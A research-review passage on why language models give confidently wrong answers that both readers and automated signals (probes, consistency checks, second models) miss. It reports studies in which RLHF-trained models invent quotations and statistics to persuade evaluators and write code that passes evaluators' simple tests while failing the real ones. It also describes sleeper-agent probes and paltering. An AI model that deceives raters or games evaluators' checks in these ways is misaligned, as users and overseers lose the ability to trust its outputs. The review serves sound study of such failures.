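A model can also be confidently wrong because two things often appear together in its training text. For example, in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked a model which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020. The model answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

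The researchers measured the strength of an association between two names by counting Wikipedia articles:

association = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

"Computer scientist" was associated about eight times as strongly with the Association for Computing Machinery (0.0785) as with the correct society (0.0099). Wang and colleagues think the model followed the general pattern instead of recalling the fact about this person.

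To test the idea in a controlled setting, they invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, a university, an employer and other attributes. They trained small models on descriptions of half of them and varied how often a person's surname determined an attribute. In one version of the test, detection methods had to distinguish questions about people in the training text from questions about new people with changed middle names. Some methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but most of them, including linear probes, did much worse when surnames determined the attribute 90% of the time. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as the link between surname and attribute grew stronger, and larger models did no better.

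Wang and colleagues then tested real models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They grouped the questions by how strongly the names in the question were associated with the model's answer. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detection method got worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the strongest associations. The researchers had less access to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, so they could measure only how often each model repeated its answer and how much confidence it stated. Both rose as the association grew stronger.

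This is a correlation on real questions, and the groups may differ in other ways, such as question difficulty. The controlled experiment makes a causal link more plausible, but its models had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

The paper also includes a proof for a simplified learner. In some regions of its input, the region predicts the label 99% of the time. Elsewhere the label is a coin flip, so the learner can only memorise it. A learner that fits its training data and generalises well gives a confidence near 0.98 throughout the predictable regions, even on examples it has never seen, so any fixed threshold below 0.98 accepts those guesses. A learner that only memorised would have low confidence on every new example, which would make its guesses easy to detect, but it couldn't answer any new question.

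In the proof, the confident guesses are right 99% of the time, so the result mainly shows that confidence can't separate remembered facts from inferred ones when the inferences are usually right. The harm comes from the exceptions, such as the guess about Adve. That guess would have been reasonable for many computer scientists, but the model's confidence didn't reflect that the question was about one person in one year.

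### Why probes can catch errors that other signals miss

Probes kept more of their ability on repeated errors in the experiments of Tan, Sun and colleagues. The difference is larger on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The table shows the AUCs of several signals that *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared on this benchmark.

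| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

If a model has learned a misconception, its probabilities and its repeated answers both reflect it. A probe uses the same model's activations but is trained on answers marked right or wrong, so it can use any difference in the activations between right and wrong answers. Across the eleven models that Cho and colleagues tested, probe AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.97.

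To train the probes, the researchers gave each model a question followed by one of the benchmark's own answers, some correct and some incorrect. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token and tested it on questions it had not seen. A simpler method did about as well. It averages the activations of the correct answers and of the incorrect answers separately, then checks which average a new activation is closer to.

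The probe seems to have learned more than a superficial feature such as a difference in length between true and false answers. A probe given only the length reached an AUC of just 0.54, while the full probe reached 0.93 even on reworded answers to unseen questions. Cho and colleagues also changed Qwen2-7B's activations while it answered. Pushing them in the direction that the probe associates with correct answers lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. Pushing them in a random direction changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The probe's direction therefore has a small effect on what the model writes.

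Still, the test's design favours probes. It pairs correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and semantic entropy has one value per question, so it can't separate them whatever the model has learned. The answers also came from the benchmark rather than the model, and a model's activations when it reads someone else's false answer may differ from those when it has just produced its own. Tan, Sun and colleagues tested probes on answers that the models had written, and the probes' AUCs of 0.69 to 0.86 on repeated errors are probably a better guide to everyday use.

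The advantage also disappeared on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on science questions, common-sense questions and a set of factual claims, while the method based on averages scored 0.91 to 0.97.

The probes' main weakness is that they transfer poorly to other datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe only on TruthfulQA and tested it on those three other sets, its average AUC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, its AUC was between 0.18 and 0.47, worse than guessing, although a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The activations contained information about correctness on both TruthfulQA and HaluEval, but the probes trained on each set found it in nearly unrelated directions.

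Training a probe on several datasets and testing it on a held-out one raised the average AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but barely helped the GPT-2 models. The probes of Tan, Sun and colleagues transferred better after training on a single dataset, perhaps because trivia and science questions are similar in form. Chauhan's probe, trained on trivia, failed on unanswerable questions. So to train a probe that catches a particular kind of confident error, someone must already have identified errors of that kind.

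### Asking a different model

A second model's answers may cast doubt on a wrong answer that one model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

They used this in a detector with two probes. One probe reads the activations of the model that wrote the answer. The other reads the activations of a second model, the verifier, while it processes the same question and answer. The final score is

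score = (1 − λ) × (score from the answering model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that they chose on separate data. For repeated errors, the combination raised the AUC range from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when the probes came from the other question set, and from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when they came from the same set.

Some of the gain comes from using a stronger model rather than from combining two. The researchers tested four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone had an AUC of 0.825.

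| Verifier | Verifier alone | Both models | Weight on verifier (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

With the largest Qwen model as the verifier, the best weight for the answering model was zero. The two 3-billion-parameter verifiers were equally good alone, so they are a better test of what a different model adds. The Llama verifier added about twice as much as the one from the answering model's family.

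The formula for two judges gives a rough estimate of how independent the probes were. If the scores follow bell curves and the weights are near the best ones, the noise in Qwen2.5-7B's probe had a correlation of about 0.75 with the noise in the smaller Qwen model's probe, and about 0.6 with the noise in the Llama model's. With no correlation, either pair would have reached an AUC of about 0.90. The two gains differ by only 0.01, so the difference between the correlations could be partly chance. But both correlations are far from zero, including the one between models from different companies.

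*Uncovering Confident Failures* (2025) describes a method that needs no training and no access to activations. It collects a few answers from each of several models of similar size and computes

total uncertainty = uncertainty within the model + disagreement between models

The second term is the gap between how similar a model's answers are to each other and how similar they are to the other models' answers. Suppose one model always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, so its answers have a similarity of 1 and its own uncertainty is 0. If its answers have an average similarity of 0.2 to the other models' answers, the second term is 0.8, and the error no longer looks confident. The method predicted correctness better than self-consistency alone across a range of models and tasks. It was most useful for detecting confident errors on questions with only one acceptable answer.

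If every model in the group answers Sydney, the second term is 0 and the wrong answer still looks certain. How often this happens depends on how much the models' errors overlap. In Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice results, described earlier, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time.

The 60% is consistent with the 9.6% for repeated errors because the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% covers all questions on which one model repeated an error, including those the other model answered correctly. For example, if Llama-3.1-70B got a hypothetical 16% of the second set of questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the overlap would be 9.6%. A second model helps mostly by being right where the first is wrong, and less by making different errors.

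Chauhan's results with AI judges support this. When Llama-3-8B judged its own TriviaQA answers, its AUC was 0.67, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.83 to 0.84 on the same answers. Using other judges helped much less with GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o reached 0.57 when judging itself, and the best of the other three models reached 0.65, still below the 0.675 from GPT-4o's own P(True). A stronger judge can correct many of the answering model's confident errors, but the strongest models have no such judge, and a user with access to a better model could ask it the question instead.

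## Wrong answers that get past both people and automated signals

A reader, like a second model, can catch an error that one model keeps repeating, but not if the reader holds the same false belief. By the common-source argument, we can expect readers and models to share some false beliefs because models learned from people.

### The common-source argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

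1. Language models learn from text that people wrote.
2. A false belief that many people write down becomes a probable answer, so the model gives it a high token probability and repeats it when asked again.
3. Readers who hold the same belief accept the answer.
4. Shared misses therefore gather on popular false beliefs.

The first premise is close to undisputed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, start from it when they ask whether models inherit human overconfidence. It is incomplete, though, because chatbots also get later training on people's ratings of their answers, which opens a second route to shared misses. How well the other premises hold depends on the kind of error. (The examples are illustrations, and current models would probably get the first and third right.)

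| Wrong answer | Where the model gets it | Does the model repeat it? | Why a reader accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | People believe it and write it down | Only if the mistake outweighs the corrections in its training text | The reader believes it too |
| An obscure botanist was a politician | "Politician" is a common answer to that kind of question | Sometimes, but it may invent a new occupation each time | The reader knows nothing about the botanist |
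| A price that rises 20% and then falls 20% is back where it started | A shortcut that people also use | If the shortcut is its usual method | The reader takes the same shortcut or doesn't check |

Popular misconceptions fit the argument best, but the second premise can fail for them too. Many people think Sydney is Australia's capital, but atlases and encyclopaedias list Canberra, and models are trained on those too. A false belief is most dangerous when people often write it down and rarely correct it. The third premise also holds only for readers who share the belief. If a third of readers think Sydney is the capital, the other two-thirds may reject the answer.

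Readers who accept the invented claim that the botanist was a politician do so because they don't know the person's real occupation, not because they share a false belief about it. A consistency check also misses the error if the model repeats the same occupation, as some models did in Chauhan's experiments, but can catch it if the model names a different one each time.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how readily people accept an answer when they have no firm view of their own. Participants answered yes-or-no questions, saw a model's answer, and could then revise theirs. Among those who had been less sure than the median, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points, but overconfidence (the gap between how often they thought they were right and how often they were) rose by 7.0 points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and overconfidence by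 14.1. Participants who had been surer than the median hardly changed.

Some reasoning slips are popular false beliefs about arithmetic, such as "up 20%, down 20%, no change", and the common-source argument applies to them directly. Others happen partway through a long derivation. Readers miss these because checking every step is slow, but a consistency check has a good chance of catching them, since the model may well slip somewhere else on the next attempt and get a different result.

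### What the data say about each premise

If models and people draw on the same false beliefs, they should choose the same wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* tested this on 3,202 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When a model answered incorrectly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer about 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking among the three wrong options at random.

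This overlap is real, but it is only weak evidence that people and automated signals miss the same errors. The students answered 60.5% of the questions correctly on average, so on an average question between 13% and 39.5% of them chose the most popular wrong option. The rest might still have accepted that option from a chatbot.

The match was also weaker in the setting closest to ordinary use. When models saw all the options, their probabilities for the letters A to D correlated with students' choices among the wrong options at 0.28 to 0.37. When models saw only the question, their probabilities for the text of each answer correlated with those choices at only 0.13 to 0.18. The phrasing problem may account for part of the drop.

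A second test is whether people and models are confident about the same questions. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.082 between people's and models' average confidence. People who said they were certain were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 when they were certain. So both make confident errors, but apparently not because the same questions make them confident. This is weak evidence against the common-source argument, because Sun and colleagues generated the questions with an algorithm so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training, which leaves little room for beliefs copied from text. The correlation also covers both right and wrong answers.

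*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined repeated samples of model answers to GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The samples settled on a wrong answer in 42% to 60% of cases. A calculation that treats every question as equally difficult predicts at most 0.6% in three of the four tests and 8.8% in the fourth. The errors must therefore be concentrated in particular questions, where nearly every sample can choose the same plausible wrong option. The paper does not settle whether the model chooses such an option because of a bias in its training text or because the option is well designed and would mislead any solver.

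*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) comes closer to identifying a cause, but from far fewer cases. Four models from different families answered the same questions, and all four were wrong together on 6 of 198 GPQA problems and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper excludes two of the six and traces each of the other four to a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared. In a chemistry problem about the enthalpy of formation (the heat that a compound absorbs or releases as it forms from its elements), the same modelling assumption led every model to the same wrong number, whereas ordinary arithmetic slips would have produced different ones.

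Four problems are too few to establish a rate, and someone who looks for a shared convention behind an agreed wrong answer will often find one. But the split between mathematics and science is what we would expect if shared errors come from learned habits. If they do, a chemist who learned the same convention would probably accept the wrong number, and a layperson would accept it for lack of any alternative.

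### Training on human approval

Training by people could also lead a model to produce errors that people accept, even if neither the model nor the people hold a false belief. Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. People rate or compare answers from the model.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings.
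3. Training adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

A wrong answer that raters accept gets the same reward as a right one, so training raises the probability of whatever raters approve of, including convincing mistakes. The model then also repeats those mistakes more often across samples. In principle, this could make human readers, token probability and sampling consistency all worse at detecting them. Simhi and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models make more of their errors with high certainty, which is at least consistent with this.

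Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on people using two tasks. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens on average, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a short program to solve a problem. For QuALITY, the researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes per question. For APPS, they recruited 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

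The evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct, and a rating above 50% counted as acceptance. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated how often people accepted wrong outputs using only the questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After | Rise in points | Relative rise |
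|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| QuALITY, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| APPS, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points, and the relative increases are more than twice as large. On QuALITY, the evaluators ended up accepting more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than chance. Their approval rate across all outputs rose by 6 to 14 points, although the models' accuracy barely improved.

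Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). Less effort therefore doesn't explain the change. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and people's rate of accepting wrong outputs rose much less, so the problem was what the original training rewarded.

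### How the wrong answers persuaded people

On QuALITY, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. In one case it made up quotations with statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained version's arguments were also more consistent, whereas the earlier version's sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors noticeable.

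In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that people check a program with about 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. For one problem, the trained model wrote an incorrect program that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test its evaluator wrote. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which led evaluators to rely on their tests instead of reading the code.

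### Whether automated signals miss the same outputs

Wen and colleagues tried only one automated signal, a kind of probe that earlier work had used on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe takes the difference between the model's activations on two short exchanges, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it isn't, and scores new outputs along that direction. It had an AUC of 0.993 on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF, even after the researchers tried a more flexible version and searched for the best settings.

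This failure is narrower than it may appear because the original probe was not trained on answers marked right or wrong, unlike the probes that kept some of their ability on repeated errors. A model that writes bad code on a trigger probably has a distinct internal state when it does so, but a model that has learned a persuasive style may not. The result is a reason not to test detectors only on planted deception. It doesn't show that a probe trained on correctness would fail here, and the researchers did not test token probability or sampling consistency.

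Even so, when people miss more errors, the number of shared misses rises even if people's misses and the signal's are independent. Suppose a signal misses 35% of wrong answers whatever the training, and its misses are unrelated to the reader's. When the reader's miss rate rises from 41.0% to 65.1%, the share of wrong answers that get past both rises from 14% to 23%. Any dependence between their misses would have an additional effect.

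### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) presents the most serious challenge to this study. It reports that the study's code cut each QuALITY story to a few hundred tokens before the model saw it. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the text.

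Under those conditions, a model can hardly learn to be right, so it learns to be convincing. Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling as reward rose. When they put the shortened stories back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. The full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or other details of the setup.

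The original researchers replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that RLHF software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. That reasonably describes hurried raters, but the evaluators in their own study did have the story. According to the critics, the paper presents neither choice as a deliberate part of the design.

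The dispute is about why the model changed, and nobody disputes that people accepted more of its wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human part of the study. On the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This could itself encourage dense code, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect on that task. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The 24-point rise is best read as the effect of training a model on approval when it can't find the right answer.

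In their replication, the trained copy of the original model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. If someone repeated a question, such a model would nearly always give the same letter, so a consistency check on its choice would accept its wrong answers while the invented quotations persuaded the reader. Checking whether its arguments stay consistent might catch more errors, because a model that makes up its evidence may make up something different each time. Neither team tested this.

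*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, points the same way with a different measure. It compared an assistant before and after RLHF and counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). In its benchmark of marketplace conversations, all four became more common after RLHF, while more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating. Because the study counted misleading language rather than wrong answers that people believed, it is stronger evidence for the incentive than for the size of the effect on readers.

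### Errors that look right but don't repeat

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the small language model that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. It gives a counterexample to the pattern so far, in which the reader and the signals seemed likely to fail together. Of 3,019 short answers for which the model stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, only 858 were correct. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability, hedging and stated confidence.

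The classifier's AUC was 0.548, and a more flexible one reached 0.566. The researchers had decided that anything below 0.60 would be useless in practice, and both were reliably below it. For three other small models, the figure ranged from 0.542 to 0.641. (The paper says that the Apple model's errors were the hardest to detect, but Google's Gemma-3-4B had the 0.542.)

Sampling the same model five times worked much better. Agreement between the five samples had an AUC of 0.749 on trivia questions and 0.789 on arithmetic word problems, compared with 0.529 and 0.519 for the model's stated confidence. The two tests used different questions, so 0.55 and 0.75 are not exactly comparable. But the model states about 99% confidence in nearly every answer, so limiting the consistency test to confident answers would probably have changed little.

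On 103 factual questions, the model was right on 44 and wrong on 59. Under a rule that withheld an answer when the samples disagreed, it answered only 29 questions and got 24 right. The rule therefore withheld about 54 of the 59 wrong answers, along with about 20 correct ones. Only the five remaining errors could be ones that both people and this signal miss.

No people took part in this audit, and the classifier stood in for readers. Readers may do better than 0.55, because they can know the answer and none of the 15 features measures whether the content is true. They may also do worse if they trust features that carry no information. Pandey and colleagues claim only that the text offers no usable cue, which is a necessary condition for harm but doesn't measure it.

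The audit still separates how convincing an answer looks from how consistently the model gives it, which the common-source argument treats as the same. A model can guess and still write a convincing answer, and asking it the same question repeatedly then exposes the guess. This is probably most common in small models such as this one, which has roughly 3 billion parameters and lacks many facts. Larger models repeat a larger share of their mistakes, so the counterexample should weaken as models grow.

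### What readers go by when they can't check

If the visible features of an answer are almost unrelated to its truth, readers who rely on them will miss errors more or less at random. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They used detailed scoring criteria in the first round, answered questions about satisfaction and performance in the second, and simply reported errors in the third, where the prompts asked about things that don't exist.

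The evaluators tended to reward length, formal structure and the number of references. They complained that clear, complete answers were too brief, and they rarely objected to irrelevant additions. On one question about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Mistral's Le Chat wrote 386, but the longer answer didn't give better information. References raised the evaluators' trust even when the sources were poor, and nobody checked them consistently.

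One prompt was a question about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the contradiction. They were academics in communication technology and knew the purpose of the study, so ordinary users would presumably notice less.

The study is small and qualitative. All three evaluators, and the two analysts who interpreted their judgments, belonged to the research team. The evaluators often disagreed. For one answer about a travel schedule, one gave the lowest score for relevance, one the middle score and one the highest. The study can show that people use surface cues, but not how often those cues mislead them. In a larger experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers trusted long explanations more but were no better at judging them, which makes the finding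 more credible.

Readers can also miss errors because an answer is long or includes references, which has little to do with shared beliefs. A consistency check doesn't use length or references, so if readers judge answers mainly by these cues, their misses should be nearly unrelated to the check's. This changes if a model has learned from people's ratings to make its wrong answers longer and add references to them, because those answers then become both more probable and more persuasive.

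### What can break a shared miss

Once a wrong answer has passed both a person's review and an automated signal, repeating either check is unlikely to help. Correcting the answer requires information that neither check had. A second model may supply some, but comparing the four models that agreed on the wrong enthalpy value would not have exposed the error.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from a model with 8 billion parameters. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

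The researchers then challenged each unanimous answer. They had the model write search queries to find support for other answers, and used those queries to retrieve medical documents. They then gave the model the documents, told it to play devil's advocate, and asked for eight new answers. Across their tests, this overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

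Counter-evidence therefore helps separate right answers from wrong ones when all the answers agree, but it leaves most shared errors unchanged. If those rates held on the 746 questions, the challenge would leave 74 to 86 of the 100 wrong answers in place and overturn 21 to 36 correct ones. Wrong answers would make up 28% to 55% of the overturned answers, compared with 13.4% of all the unanimous answers. The instruction to argue the other side, rather than the documents, may also have caused some of the changes.

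Wang, Wang and Yang combined the challenge with a second check, which measures whether the eight explanations support one another. They reason that a model that has learned the answer will explain it the same way each time, while its explanations for a shared error will differ. That seems right for invented details such as the botanist's occupation. But a popular misconception usually comes with its own popular explanation, and the four models in the chemistry problem all used the same false assumption. A rule using both checks answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%.

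The new information needed to catch an error depends on the kind of error. An atlas settles the question of Australia's capital. For the botanist, a search may find nothing, which is a reason to doubt a confident answer but doesn't show what the true occupation was. A web page that repeats the model's mistake doesn't help. Programs need harder tests, such as those in the APPS benchmark, which has 34 per problem on average and exposes programs that pass everything a hurried evaluator tries.

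It is hard to know which answers to look up, because neither people nor automated signals flag these errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, someone who looked up 100 of the answers that both accept would find about 7 errors. That much checking for 7 corrections makes sense mainly where mistakes are serious, as in medicine. In a randomised trial that Wang, Wang and Yang cite, wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had trained in the use of AI and were free to ignore the suggestions.
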